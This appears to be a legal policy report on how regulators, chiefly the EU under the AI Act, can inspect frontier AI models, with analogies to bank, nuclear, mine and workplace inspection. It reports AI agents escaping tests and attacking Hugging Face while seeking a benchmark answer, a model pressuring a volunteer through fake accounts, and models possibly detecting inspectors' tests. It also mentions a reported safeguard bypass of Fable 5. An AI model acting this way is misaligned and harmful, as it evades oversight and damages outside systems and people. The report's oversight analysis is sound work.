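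Outside experts may carry out an evaluation for the Commission. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the model's developer or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. Most people who have tested frontier models probably have such contracts, so a strict approach would leave few candidates. Christoph describes the unit that oversees these models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030.

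In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including stopping a model from reaching the market, but only if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement. The legal basis for this power is also uncertain. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, which appear only in the implementing regulation, and such a regulation may not add powers that the Act does not contain. The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases. But the Act gives the Commission explicit powers to restrict a model, so a court might see less need to imply another.

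### Premises, staff and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission can inspect general-purpose models only through documents, written answers and remote or technical access. Neither Articles 90 to 93 nor the implementing regulation allows its officials to enter a building or summon an engineer for questioning.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), created a power of entry in July 2026, but for AI systems rather than models. In the Act's terms, a model is the trained component and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Office also supervises systems that form part of very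 large online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, it may carry out remote or on-site inspections and order a company to retain data and documents. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, officials may also interview people during these inspections.

So the AI Office might be able to enter OpenAI's offices in Dublin to inspect a chatbot, but not to inspect the model behind it. One visit could easily reveal information about both, and the Omnibus restricts the use of that information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to include the rules on models. But the visit would have to be a genuine inspection of the system, and officials would have to tell the company its subject and purpose. EU officials also cannot force their way into offices in the United States, so entry is of limited value when a developer's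 main offices and computers are there, a problem that remote access avoids.

If national law requires a judge's authorisation for an on-site inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the inspection decision. The Act doesn't require suspicion before every inspection of a system, but the AI Office might struggle to satisfy a national judge if it couldn't name a suspected infringement.

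### Models that are still in testing

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The AI Office therefore has a weak claim to examine a new model that a developer in California keeps for its own engineers, however capable the model is. Letting staff in the Union use the model might count as putting it into service there. But the Act defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, and it applies to developers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the market.

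The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet fits this definition poorly.

The incidents of summer 2026 made this question urgent. In July, an OpenAI agent in an internal test used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the agent was looking for the solution to the benchmark it was meant to solve. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia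 indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

Even if the courts accept that view, officials could examine an unreleased model only after an incident, such as an attack by the model.

A different argument would allow earlier checks. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, so the Commission could ask the developer of a model already on the market how it assessed the dangers of building and testing that model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who suggest something similar, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument fits the wording of Article 55 fairly well, but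 it would not cover a model that the developer never puts on the market.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set of requests concerned safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, the Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

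The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but it must not mislead if it answers. Article 91 gives developers of models no such option. They "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't, so ignoring a request because of its title would be a considerable risk.

On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened the scientific panel to discuss agents that had escaped their developers' control. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but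 that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Requests for information are of little use in such cases, because a company cannot report something it hasn't noticed.

In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluations under Article 92. It seems to be preparing for them, since its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

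Proceedings over the July incidents would also face a timing problem. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the power to fine them began only on 2 August 2026. A company would have a good argument that EU law bars fines for conduct that ended before that date. Later incidents, and misleading answers to the Commission's questions, would not raise this problem.

### What the competition cases require of inspectors

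No court has ruled on these powers yet. The most useful precedents come from competition law, where the Commission has searched companies and demanded their records for decades.

In 1987 Commission officials tried to inspect the German chemical company Hoechst, which they suspected of fixing plastics prices. Hoechst refused to let them in without a warrant. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989) the Court of Justice held that EU law protects companies as well as people against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities. Inspectors must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, so that the company knows how far it must cooperate. But the Court also ruled that they may search for information "not already known or fully identified", because an inspection would be pointless if they could ask only for documents they could identify beforehand.

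A lawyer for the AI Office would quote those words because they support an open-ended search for evidence, though the words don't necessarily let the Office investigate whatever it chooses. The officials at Hoechst didn't know which documents they would find, but they knew they were looking for evidence of a plastics cartel.

In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a national judge may ask the Commission to explain its suspicions before authorising force, but may not see its file or question the need for the inspection. The Omnibus repeats this rule almost word for word for inspections of AI systems.

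The EU courts have also required the Commission to have reasonable grounds for its suspicions. In *Nexans* (2012), the Commission had ordered an inspection covering electric cables in general, with high-voltage underwater and underground cables as examples. The General Court found reasonable grounds for suspicion only about the high-voltage cables and annulled the rest of the decision. In its 2023 *Intermarché* ruling, the Court of Justice annulled inspections of French supermarket groups because the Commission had based its suspicions largely on interviews with suppliers that it had not recorded properly and so could not rely on.

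*Deutsche Bahn* (2015) concerned what officials may look for during an inspection. Commission officials visited the German railway company to investigate how it supplied electricity for trains. The Commission had told them beforehand about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary, and they found documents about it during the visit. Evidence of another infringement that inspectors find by chance can normally justify a new inquiry. The Court held that the officials had not found these documents by chance, because they already knew about the complaint, and it annulled the two inspection decisions that followed. It also held that EU law does not require a judge's approval before every inspection, provided that judges can fully review the decision afterwards.

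The rules on stating a purpose also apply to written requests for information. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Commission had sent a cement company a very long questionnaire with a vague explanation of the suspected infringement. The Court of Justice annulled the request, stressing that the Commission was already more than two years into its investigation and should by then have been able to say more. The ruling implies that a request at the start of an inquiry may be less precise.

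The European Court of Human Rights is not an EU court, but EU judges follow its case law on the European Convention on Human Rights when they interpret the matching rights in the EU's Charter. In *Italgomme v. Italy* (2025), Italian tax inspectors had entered business premises and examined or copied records. The court found a violation of the right to respect for the home and correspondence, because Italian law gave the authorities unfettered discretion over when to inspect and how much to examine, without adequate review by a court. The main fault was in the legislation, so careful conduct by the inspectors would not have prevented the violation.

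### Which of these limits apply to remote access

Unlike a raid, remote access to a model doesn't bring officials to the developer's offices with a court order, and staff can keep working. But remote access can last for months, and the model's weights may be worth more than anything in those offices.

The Commission clearly has to state a purpose, since Article 92 requires it and the Court of Justice enforced a similar duty for a written request in *HeidelbergCement*. The general protection in *Hoechst* against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention also applies, because it does not depend on officials entering premises. The European Court of Human Rights has also treated a demand for electronic data as an interference with a company's rights. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials had ordered companies to let them copy an entire server, which held much irrelevant material.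 The court upheld the order because the law provided adequate safeguards, including a right to complain and a requirement to keep the copy sealed while the complaint was pending.

The national judge's role in *Roquette Frères* does not apply under the AI Act, because the AI Office needs no local police or warrant to log in to a model with the developer's cooperation. If the developer refuses, the Commission's remedy is a fine.

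It is much less clear whether the Commission needs reasonable suspicion before it asks for access to a model. A developer would argue that *Nexans* and *Intermarché* reflect a general protection against fishing expeditions, and that access to weights is at least as intrusive as a search of filing cabinets. The Commission would answer that competition inspectors look for infringements, so suspicion of an infringement is the natural check on them. Article 92 separates the investigation of systemic risk from the assessment of compliance, and requiring suspicion of a breach would erase that distinction. The Commission probably has the better argument. But a court that did not require suspicion would want another safeguard against arbitrary selection, such as published criteria for which models the AI Office examines and when.

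*Italgomme* would then matter because its test applies to the law itself, not the individual decision. The AI Act compares quite well with the Italian rules, since it limits systemic-risk evaluations to a class of models and requires reasons for each request. The implementing regulation adds a specified form of access, and the EU courts can review the result. But neither text sets out how officials should choose between models or how often they may return. A developer evaluated for the fourth time in a year, when its rivals had not been evaluated at all, would have a fair complaint.

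Under *Orkem* (1989), which limits requests for information more than tests, the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit an infringement. It could ask for all test results that surprised the developer's staff, but not for a list of the systemic risks that the developer unlawfully failed to assess. Because *Deutsche Bahn* accepts review after the event, a developer gets less protection in advance than the American rule in *Patel* would give it. The developer can sue to annul an access decision, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. If the developer refuses access in the meantime, the Commission can fine it before any judge has ruled on the objection.

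### An access decision that states only "to investigate unknown systemic risks"

Suppose a frontier model has been on the European market for two months and nobody has reported an incident. The AI Office adopts a decision requiring full access to the model's weights and source code for six months, with the same permissions as the developer's staff. Under "purpose and reasons", the Office writes only "to investigate unknown systemic risks".

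The purpose probably falls within Article 92, given the definition discussed above. But the developer cannot tell from the decision why the AI Office chose this model, or why testing for unknown risks requires source code rather than queries. A judge could not tell either, and so could not assess whether the demand is proportionate. The Commission could cite *HeidelbergCement*, which allows less precise reasons at the start of an inquiry, but only for details officials cannot yet know, and they do know why they picked the model. The EU courts would very probably annul this decision.

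Officials could also use the same sentence to conceal a specific suspicion. Suppose a whistleblower had told the AI Office that the model secretly favoured one politician, and officials wrote "unknown systemic risks" to avoid revealing this. They would be in much the same position as the inspectors in *Deutsche Bahn*, who arrived knowing about a matter that their decision did not mention. Officials could protect the whistleblower and still name the subject by stating that they will examine whether the model has hidden loyalties, without saying how they came to suspect it.

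Now suppose the AI Office has no tip and rewrites the decision honestly. It explains that the model can work on its own for many hours, that three comparable models attacked outside systems during tests, and that the developer's published evaluations covered only short tasks. It will therefore test long tasks for unexpected behaviour that could affect public security. It asks for a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and enough computing capacity for a stated number of runs over eight weeks. It adds that it will request the weights in a separate decision if the runs produce behaviour it can't explain without them.

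This decision still names no hazard, but the developer can see what it has to provide and can contest any item that seems excessive. A court would probably uphold the decision, and if it thought one part went too far, it could annul only that part, as in *Nexans*. If the runs revealed that the model also favoured a politician, the officials would have found this bias by chance and could open a new inquiry into it.

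Careful drafting matters even if the model turns out to be dangerous. When an EU court annuls an inspection decision, the Commission generally cannot use the evidence it gathered, and in *Deutsche Bahn* the court also annulled later decisions based on an improper search. Officials who relied on the one-sentence version might discover a serious hazard and then lose the legal right to act on it. They would have to find the hazard again by lawful means while the model stayed on sale.

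## How do other fields authorise inspectors to look for unknown dangers?

Legislatures have given inspectors open-ended powers since the nineteenth century. The laws on American banks, nuclear plants and mines, and on British workplaces, all let officials inspect without an accident or a suspected breach. None of these laws lists every danger an inspector may look for, but they leave the dangers unspecified in different ways.

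### Banks

The Comptroller of the Currency charters and oversees national banks in the United States. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, the Comptroller's examiners visit each bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. A separate provision, 12 U.S.C. 1820(d), requires a "full-scope, on-site examination" of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition. A bank is subject to these examinations simply because it is a national or insured bank, and "all the affairs" covers almost everything it does.

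Examiners also need a standard to judge what they find. Since 1966, regulators have been able to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, even if no specific rule prohibits it. Congress did not define the phrase. The usual definition comes from John Horne, a regulator of savings institutions, who told Congress that it meant conduct contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could cause abnormal risk or loss. This definition can cover financial products invented after 1966, but it assumes that prudent bankers broadly agree on how to run a bank. AI developers agree on some practices, such as testing for cyber and biological risks before release, but they have no accepted standard for how a prudent company should respond to strange behaviour it cannot explain.

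Regulators who can stretch a vague legal standard to cover new dangers can also narrow it without asking Congress. In October 2025, two of the three federal bank regulators proposed focusing the phrase "unsafe or unsound" on practices likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, describes the proposal in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* and thinks it is a serious mistake.

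The law on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees mortgage companies, debt collectors and other financial businesses, offers the best model for inspecting for unidentified hazards. Under 12 U.S.C. 5514, as published by FindLaw, the Bureau must examine these companies periodically for the purposes of assessing their compliance, learning about their activities and systems, and "detecting and assessing risks to consumers". The U.S. Code has an almost identical clause for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Because detecting risks is a separate purpose, a company cannot object that the examiners have no breach in mind. The Bureau lost the college accreditation case because it was using a different power, to investigate violations, which requires it to state the conduct under investigation.

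The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can supervise some companies only if it has reasonable cause to believe that they pose a risk to consumers. CFPB's *What is nonbank supervision?* explains that the company first receives a notice and a chance to respond. Once a company is under supervision, the Bureau does not have to show a new risk before each examination. A legislature could create a similar power over AI developers whose models fall below a computation threshold but look dangerous for other reasons.

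In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court distinguished supervision from law enforcement. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for private lending data to find out whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. Federal law largely bars states from exercising "visitorial powers" over national banks, meaning a government's power to supervise a corporation and inspect its books. Five Justices held that New York could still sue a bank to enforce its own laws, but that the attorney general could not demand the records by issuing his own subpoenas. In a lawsuit, the state must make a specific claim, and judges can prevent "undirected rummaging through bank books and records for evidence of some unknown wrongdoing".

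The case implies that a supervisor may do some of the open-ended searching that a litigant may not. But the court was deciding which government could supervise national banks, not how far the Fourth Amendment lets a supervisor search. Banks also accept supervision in return for a charter, insured deposits and access to emergency central bank loans. AI developers have made no such bargain, so a court might be less willing to accept the same intrusion on them.

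The hazards differ too, because an AI model could cause harm in many unrelated ways, while the main danger from even a novel bank product is that the bank loses money and cannot pay its depositors. Bank examiners can therefore focus on the bank's finances. But Tarullo notes that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure directly, so rules use substitutes such as a minimum level of capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses. When an early capital rule exempted credit lines of up to a year, banks began offering many lines of just under a year, which satisfied the rule while increasing the risk. AI regulators face the same problem, since training computation and test scores are also substitutes for danger. An inspector inside the company has a better chance of noticing when these measures stop tracking that danger.

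### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at American nuclear power plants. Its main inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires anyone who holds or applies for a licence to permit inspection of records, premises and activities "as may be necessary to effectuate the purposes of the Act". Those purposes include protecting public health and safety, so the rule does not need to name a hazard. Holding or applying for a licence is the only trigger for inspection. This describes the rule as it stood in 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations.

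A US nuclear plant must give inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector can therefore walk into the control room at night or notice that a repair keeps being postponed. This suits a search for unknown hazards because the inspector sees ordinary operations, whereas a visitor who makes an appointment may see a prepared demonstration. The NRC also limits how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, to reduce the risk that the inspector becomes too close to its staff.

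These inspectors work from decades of engineering knowledge. Engineers map the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each sequence is. If an inspector finds a broken pump, the NRC can estimate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million usually counts as minor, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 puts the finding in the most serious category. Nobody can make a similar estimate for an AI model that once created fake accounts to pressure a volunteer.

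Even with this knowledge and access, inspectors miss hazards. In 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Engineers had known for years that boric acid corrodes this kind of steel, and the NRC had resident inspectors on site while the damage was growing.

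### Mines

Congress set the frequency of mine inspections in 30 U.S.C. 813, which requires federal officials to inspect every underground mine "in its entirety at least four times a year" and every surface mine at least twice a year, without advance notice. Inspectors do not need to suspect the operator of anything, and officials cannot exempt companies they favour or inspect only those they dislike.

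The inspectors check compliance with safety standards, but the statute also requires them to gather information about the causes of accidents and disease and to determine "whether an imminent danger exists". An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can correct it, whether or not it breaches a standard. An inspector who finds one must order miners out of the affected area. A government lawyer defending an AI statute could cite *Donovan v. Dewey*, in which the Supreme Court upheld this scheme even though its inspectors look for more than breaches of standards.

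Congress also requires inspectors to make a spot check at least every five working days, at irregular intervals, if a mine releases more than a million cubic feet of methane in 24 hours. Congress could base this rule on a measurement because engineers know how methane explodes. The nearest equivalent for AI is training computation, which is a better measure of the effort that went into a model than of the model's danger. Models can also change faster than mines. Four visits a year might be enough to keep track of a tunnel, but a developer could train, use and replace an internal model between visits.

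Surprise visits can fail as well. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, and investigators found that staff had routinely warned people underground when inspectors arrived. At an AI company, the model might detect the inspector's test even if no employee gave a warning.

### British workplaces

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places general duties on employers that are not limited to specified hazards. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people the business puts at risk. Almost any danger to health or safety could involve a breach of these duties, so an inspector checking compliance can also look for a danger that no regulation mentions. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic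 risks works in much the same way.

Section 20 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets inspectors use their powers to carry the Act into effect, without first suspecting a breach. They may enter premises at any reasonable time if they have reason to believe entry is necessary for that purpose, and at any time if they think the situation may be dangerous. Once inside, they may make "such examination and investigation as may in any circumstances be necessary". They may take samples, have a dangerous-looking article dismantled or tested, and require people to answer questions. Prosecutors cannot use these compelled answers against the person who gave them, which should make it easier for an engineer to speak frankly.

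Section 22 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 allows an inspector to prohibit an activity that the inspector believes involves a risk of serious personal injury, whether or not the employer has broken the law. An inspector can therefore stop a danger that nobody foresaw, even if a court would not convict the employer for it. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), a case about dangerous bacteria in a museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors had to show only a possibility of danger to the public, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. But the House of Lords said in *R v Chargot* (2008) that trivial or fanciful risks do not count, and *R v HTM* (2006) lets an employer argue that it could not reasonably have guarded against something unforeseeable.

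The words "reasonably practicable" require a comparison between the risk and the cost of reducing it. For an unguarded saw, an inspector knows roughly how often such saws injure people, what a guard costs and how well it works. For a model that sometimes ignores its instructions, the inspector and the developer might disagree on all three, and a tribunal would have little evidence to settle the argument.

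### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Wills argues that the government could model AI oversight on bank supervision, building expertise and an early-warning system now, putting off rigid rules, and tightening oversight quickly if serious risks or wrongdoing emerged. Supervisors would begin with regular reports from developers, then ask for more detail about anything worrying and sit in on internal meetings. They would learn about new abilities and how developers were using their own models before the public did. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. Later they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

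Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, if the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and if supervision could actually achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. He wants supervision to have a clear scope and supervisors to have enough technical expertise to deal with developers. They would also need strong information security, because an agency that holds sensitive details from every developer is an obvious target for hackers. He admits that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but hopes that public service and real authority will attract good people.

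The easiest part of the test is showing that the objective is important. It is harder to show that supervision could achieve it, because Wills relies on older fields where supervisors usually know what a failure looks like.

### What can go wrong with supervision

Wills concedes that supervisors can become too deferential to the companies they oversee, a mild form of regulatory capture. Tarullo, writing about banks, doubts the usual explanation that this generally happens because officials hope to work for those companies. He argues that banks probably want to hire the most rigorous examiners, and cites research suggesting that they recruit examiners for their expertise rather than to reward leniency. He sees greater problems in how supervisors' work is defined and checked.

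Congress has never said how safe it wants supervisors to make banks. It cannot want banks to be perfectly safe, since a bank that took no risks would make no loans. Without a target, it is hard to say what supervisors should have done, and people can blame them for almost any failure. An AI law aimed at "serious risks" would have the same weakness unless it included some guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

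Supervisors are also more likely to be held accountable for being too strict than for being too lenient. A bank can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress when a supervisor demands too much, but outsiders seldom find out that a supervisor was too lenient until a bank fails, perhaps years later. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) write in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that supervisors have exercised their discretion mostly in secret for more than 160 years. The secrecy lets an agency's leaders relax supervision without changing a published rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation".

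His most important point for unidentified hazards is that checklists can discourage examiners from looking for them. An agency's leaders cannot watch what their examiners do each day, so they issue priorities, which accumulate into a list. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, but neglecting an item to pursue a private suspicion is a career risk, and the suspicion will probably come to nothing. As the list grows, there is also less time for anything else. Leaders who care about rigour may therefore cause their staff to miss the dangers that nobody put on the list. The same could easily happen at an AI regulator, with inspectors running the standard cyber and biological tests and leaving an odd log unread.

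For the eight largest American banks, the Federal Reserve has tried to avoid this by bringing examiners together with economists and market specialists in committees where they can raise half-formed worries. Some staff told Tarullo that even these committees had become rigid. He thinks the cost and the shortage of skilled people rule them out for thousands of smaller banks, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. He also suggests that AI software could flag anomalies in a bank's records, and that examiners could be required to report how they dealt with each one. This would make warnings harder to ignore, but examiners would still have to judge which ones were serious.

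### What the evidence shows

The best evidence that inspection prevents harm comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-injury industries, which California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection, with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival.

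This is strong evidence because officials chose the workplaces at random. If they had picked those with the worst recent records, injuries might have fallen anyway once a run of bad luck ended. The study supports visiting companies without waiting for a complaint, and it weakens the claim that such visits must damage business. But the inspectors were mostly looking for familiar dangers, and injuries are common enough to count. There are too few frontier AI developers for a similar trial, and the worst harms from AI will hopefully be too rare to measure this way.

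The same researchers later studied a federal programme that also chose some workplaces at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Better targeting could have more than doubled the number prevented. That targeting would have relied on injury records from thousands of workplaces, and no regulator has comparable records for AI models.

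The failure of Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the limits of broad powers. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had grown fourfold in a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had also put much of its deposits into long-term bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported about $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion, according to Tarullo.

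In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, based on internal documents and interviews with staff. It concluded that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the bank's weaknesses were, and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. When its risk models produced bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions, and supervisors did not act firmly in response.

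One failure cannot show how often supervision works, because successes are mostly invisible and mistakes look more obvious in hindsight. Tarullo says that studies of larger samples suggest, on the whole, that supervision has made banks safer. But the supervisors in this case had the legal powers they needed, and the danger was already known. The bank's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so any examiner could have calculated that they would lose roughly 6% of their value for each percentage-point rise in interest rates.

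### Inspecting before the science is settled

AI inspectors have no such calculation to rely on. This makes wide discretion riskier, because neither the company nor a court can easily check an inspector's judgement against shared knowledge. However, if regulators waited for the science, they would lack some of the information needed to develop it, because companies hold much of the evidence.

In 1910, when many American mine operators still doubted that coal dust could explode without methane, Congress created the Bureau of Mines to study the causes of mining disasters. The Bureau set off explosions in an experimental mine in Pennsylvania and showed that dust alone could explode. Congress did not give federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines until 1941, or the power to order miners out of dangerous ones until 1952.

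## What do American and British laws and proposals authorise?

American bank examiners and British workplace inspectors have open-ended inspection powers, but neither country had passed a comparable law for frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Officials have instead relied on agreements with developers, statutes written for other purposes and, in one case, an export-control letter.

### Federal powers already in force

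President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting duty on AI developers. The duty lasted little more than a year, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers but never finished it.

Biden used only part of the power in section 705 of the Act, which also lets the government inspect premises and property and take sworn testimony. Before using it, officials must establish that no other agency already has adequate data, and a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. An official could perhaps define the purpose as finding unexpected behaviour in models above a computation threshold. But the inquiry must also serve the Act, which concerns the industrial capacity needed for national defence, including the protection of critical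 infrastructure. Looking for a model's tendency to attack power companies would fit that purpose much better than looking for a hidden loyalty to a politician. Congress renews most of the Act only for limited periods, so officials would have to check that section 705 was in force.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power to ask questions. Section 6(b) of its statute, which the Supreme Court applied in *Morton Salt*, lets it order companies to report on their business and practices even when it does not suspect a violation. In September 2025 it used section 6(b) to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC could similarly ask all frontier developers for the test results that surprised their staff. But it would have to rely on the companies' answers, because section 6(b) does not let officials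 run a model themselves. To act on a danger it learned about, the FTC would normally have to show an unfair or deceptive practice.

Federal officials run models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but only by agreement with developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The accord that Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies in September is also voluntary. AP reports that it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety.

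Trump could not have made these arrangements compulsory on his own authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Officials therefore need a statute to compel a developer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that, under export controls, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort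 its users by nationality, so it suspended everyone's access to both models within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation is plainly a poor basis for an order covering every foreigner in the world. The other provision, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is a better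 basis, but it still requires an export.

It is doubtful that a customer who types a question into a model receives an export. Export rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a customer sees only the model's answer, never its weights or code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers (distillation). But the rules on releases inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department's reading is therefore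 strained, and since *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible for at least some of what the department wanted. The weights are clearly technology, so the department could restrict which foreign employees handle them. It could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled information. Neither argument easily justifies a ban on all foreign use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

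No court ruled on the question while the order was in force. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the department soon lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide. The export statute also exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of agencies, which would have made any challenge harder.

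The dispute was mainly about facts that an inspection could have settled. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Officials with access to both Fable 5 and a competitor's model could have run the same test on each and compared the results. The export statute lets officials demand records and testimony to administer export controls, but it gives them no general mandate to examine how dangerous a model is.

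Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that, without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have no option but to issue one-off private orders like this one. Such orders are fast, and a few hours would have mattered if the danger had been as grave as Sacks described. But the department singled out one company, and there was no published standard for what Anthropic had to fix.

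### The FRONTIER Act

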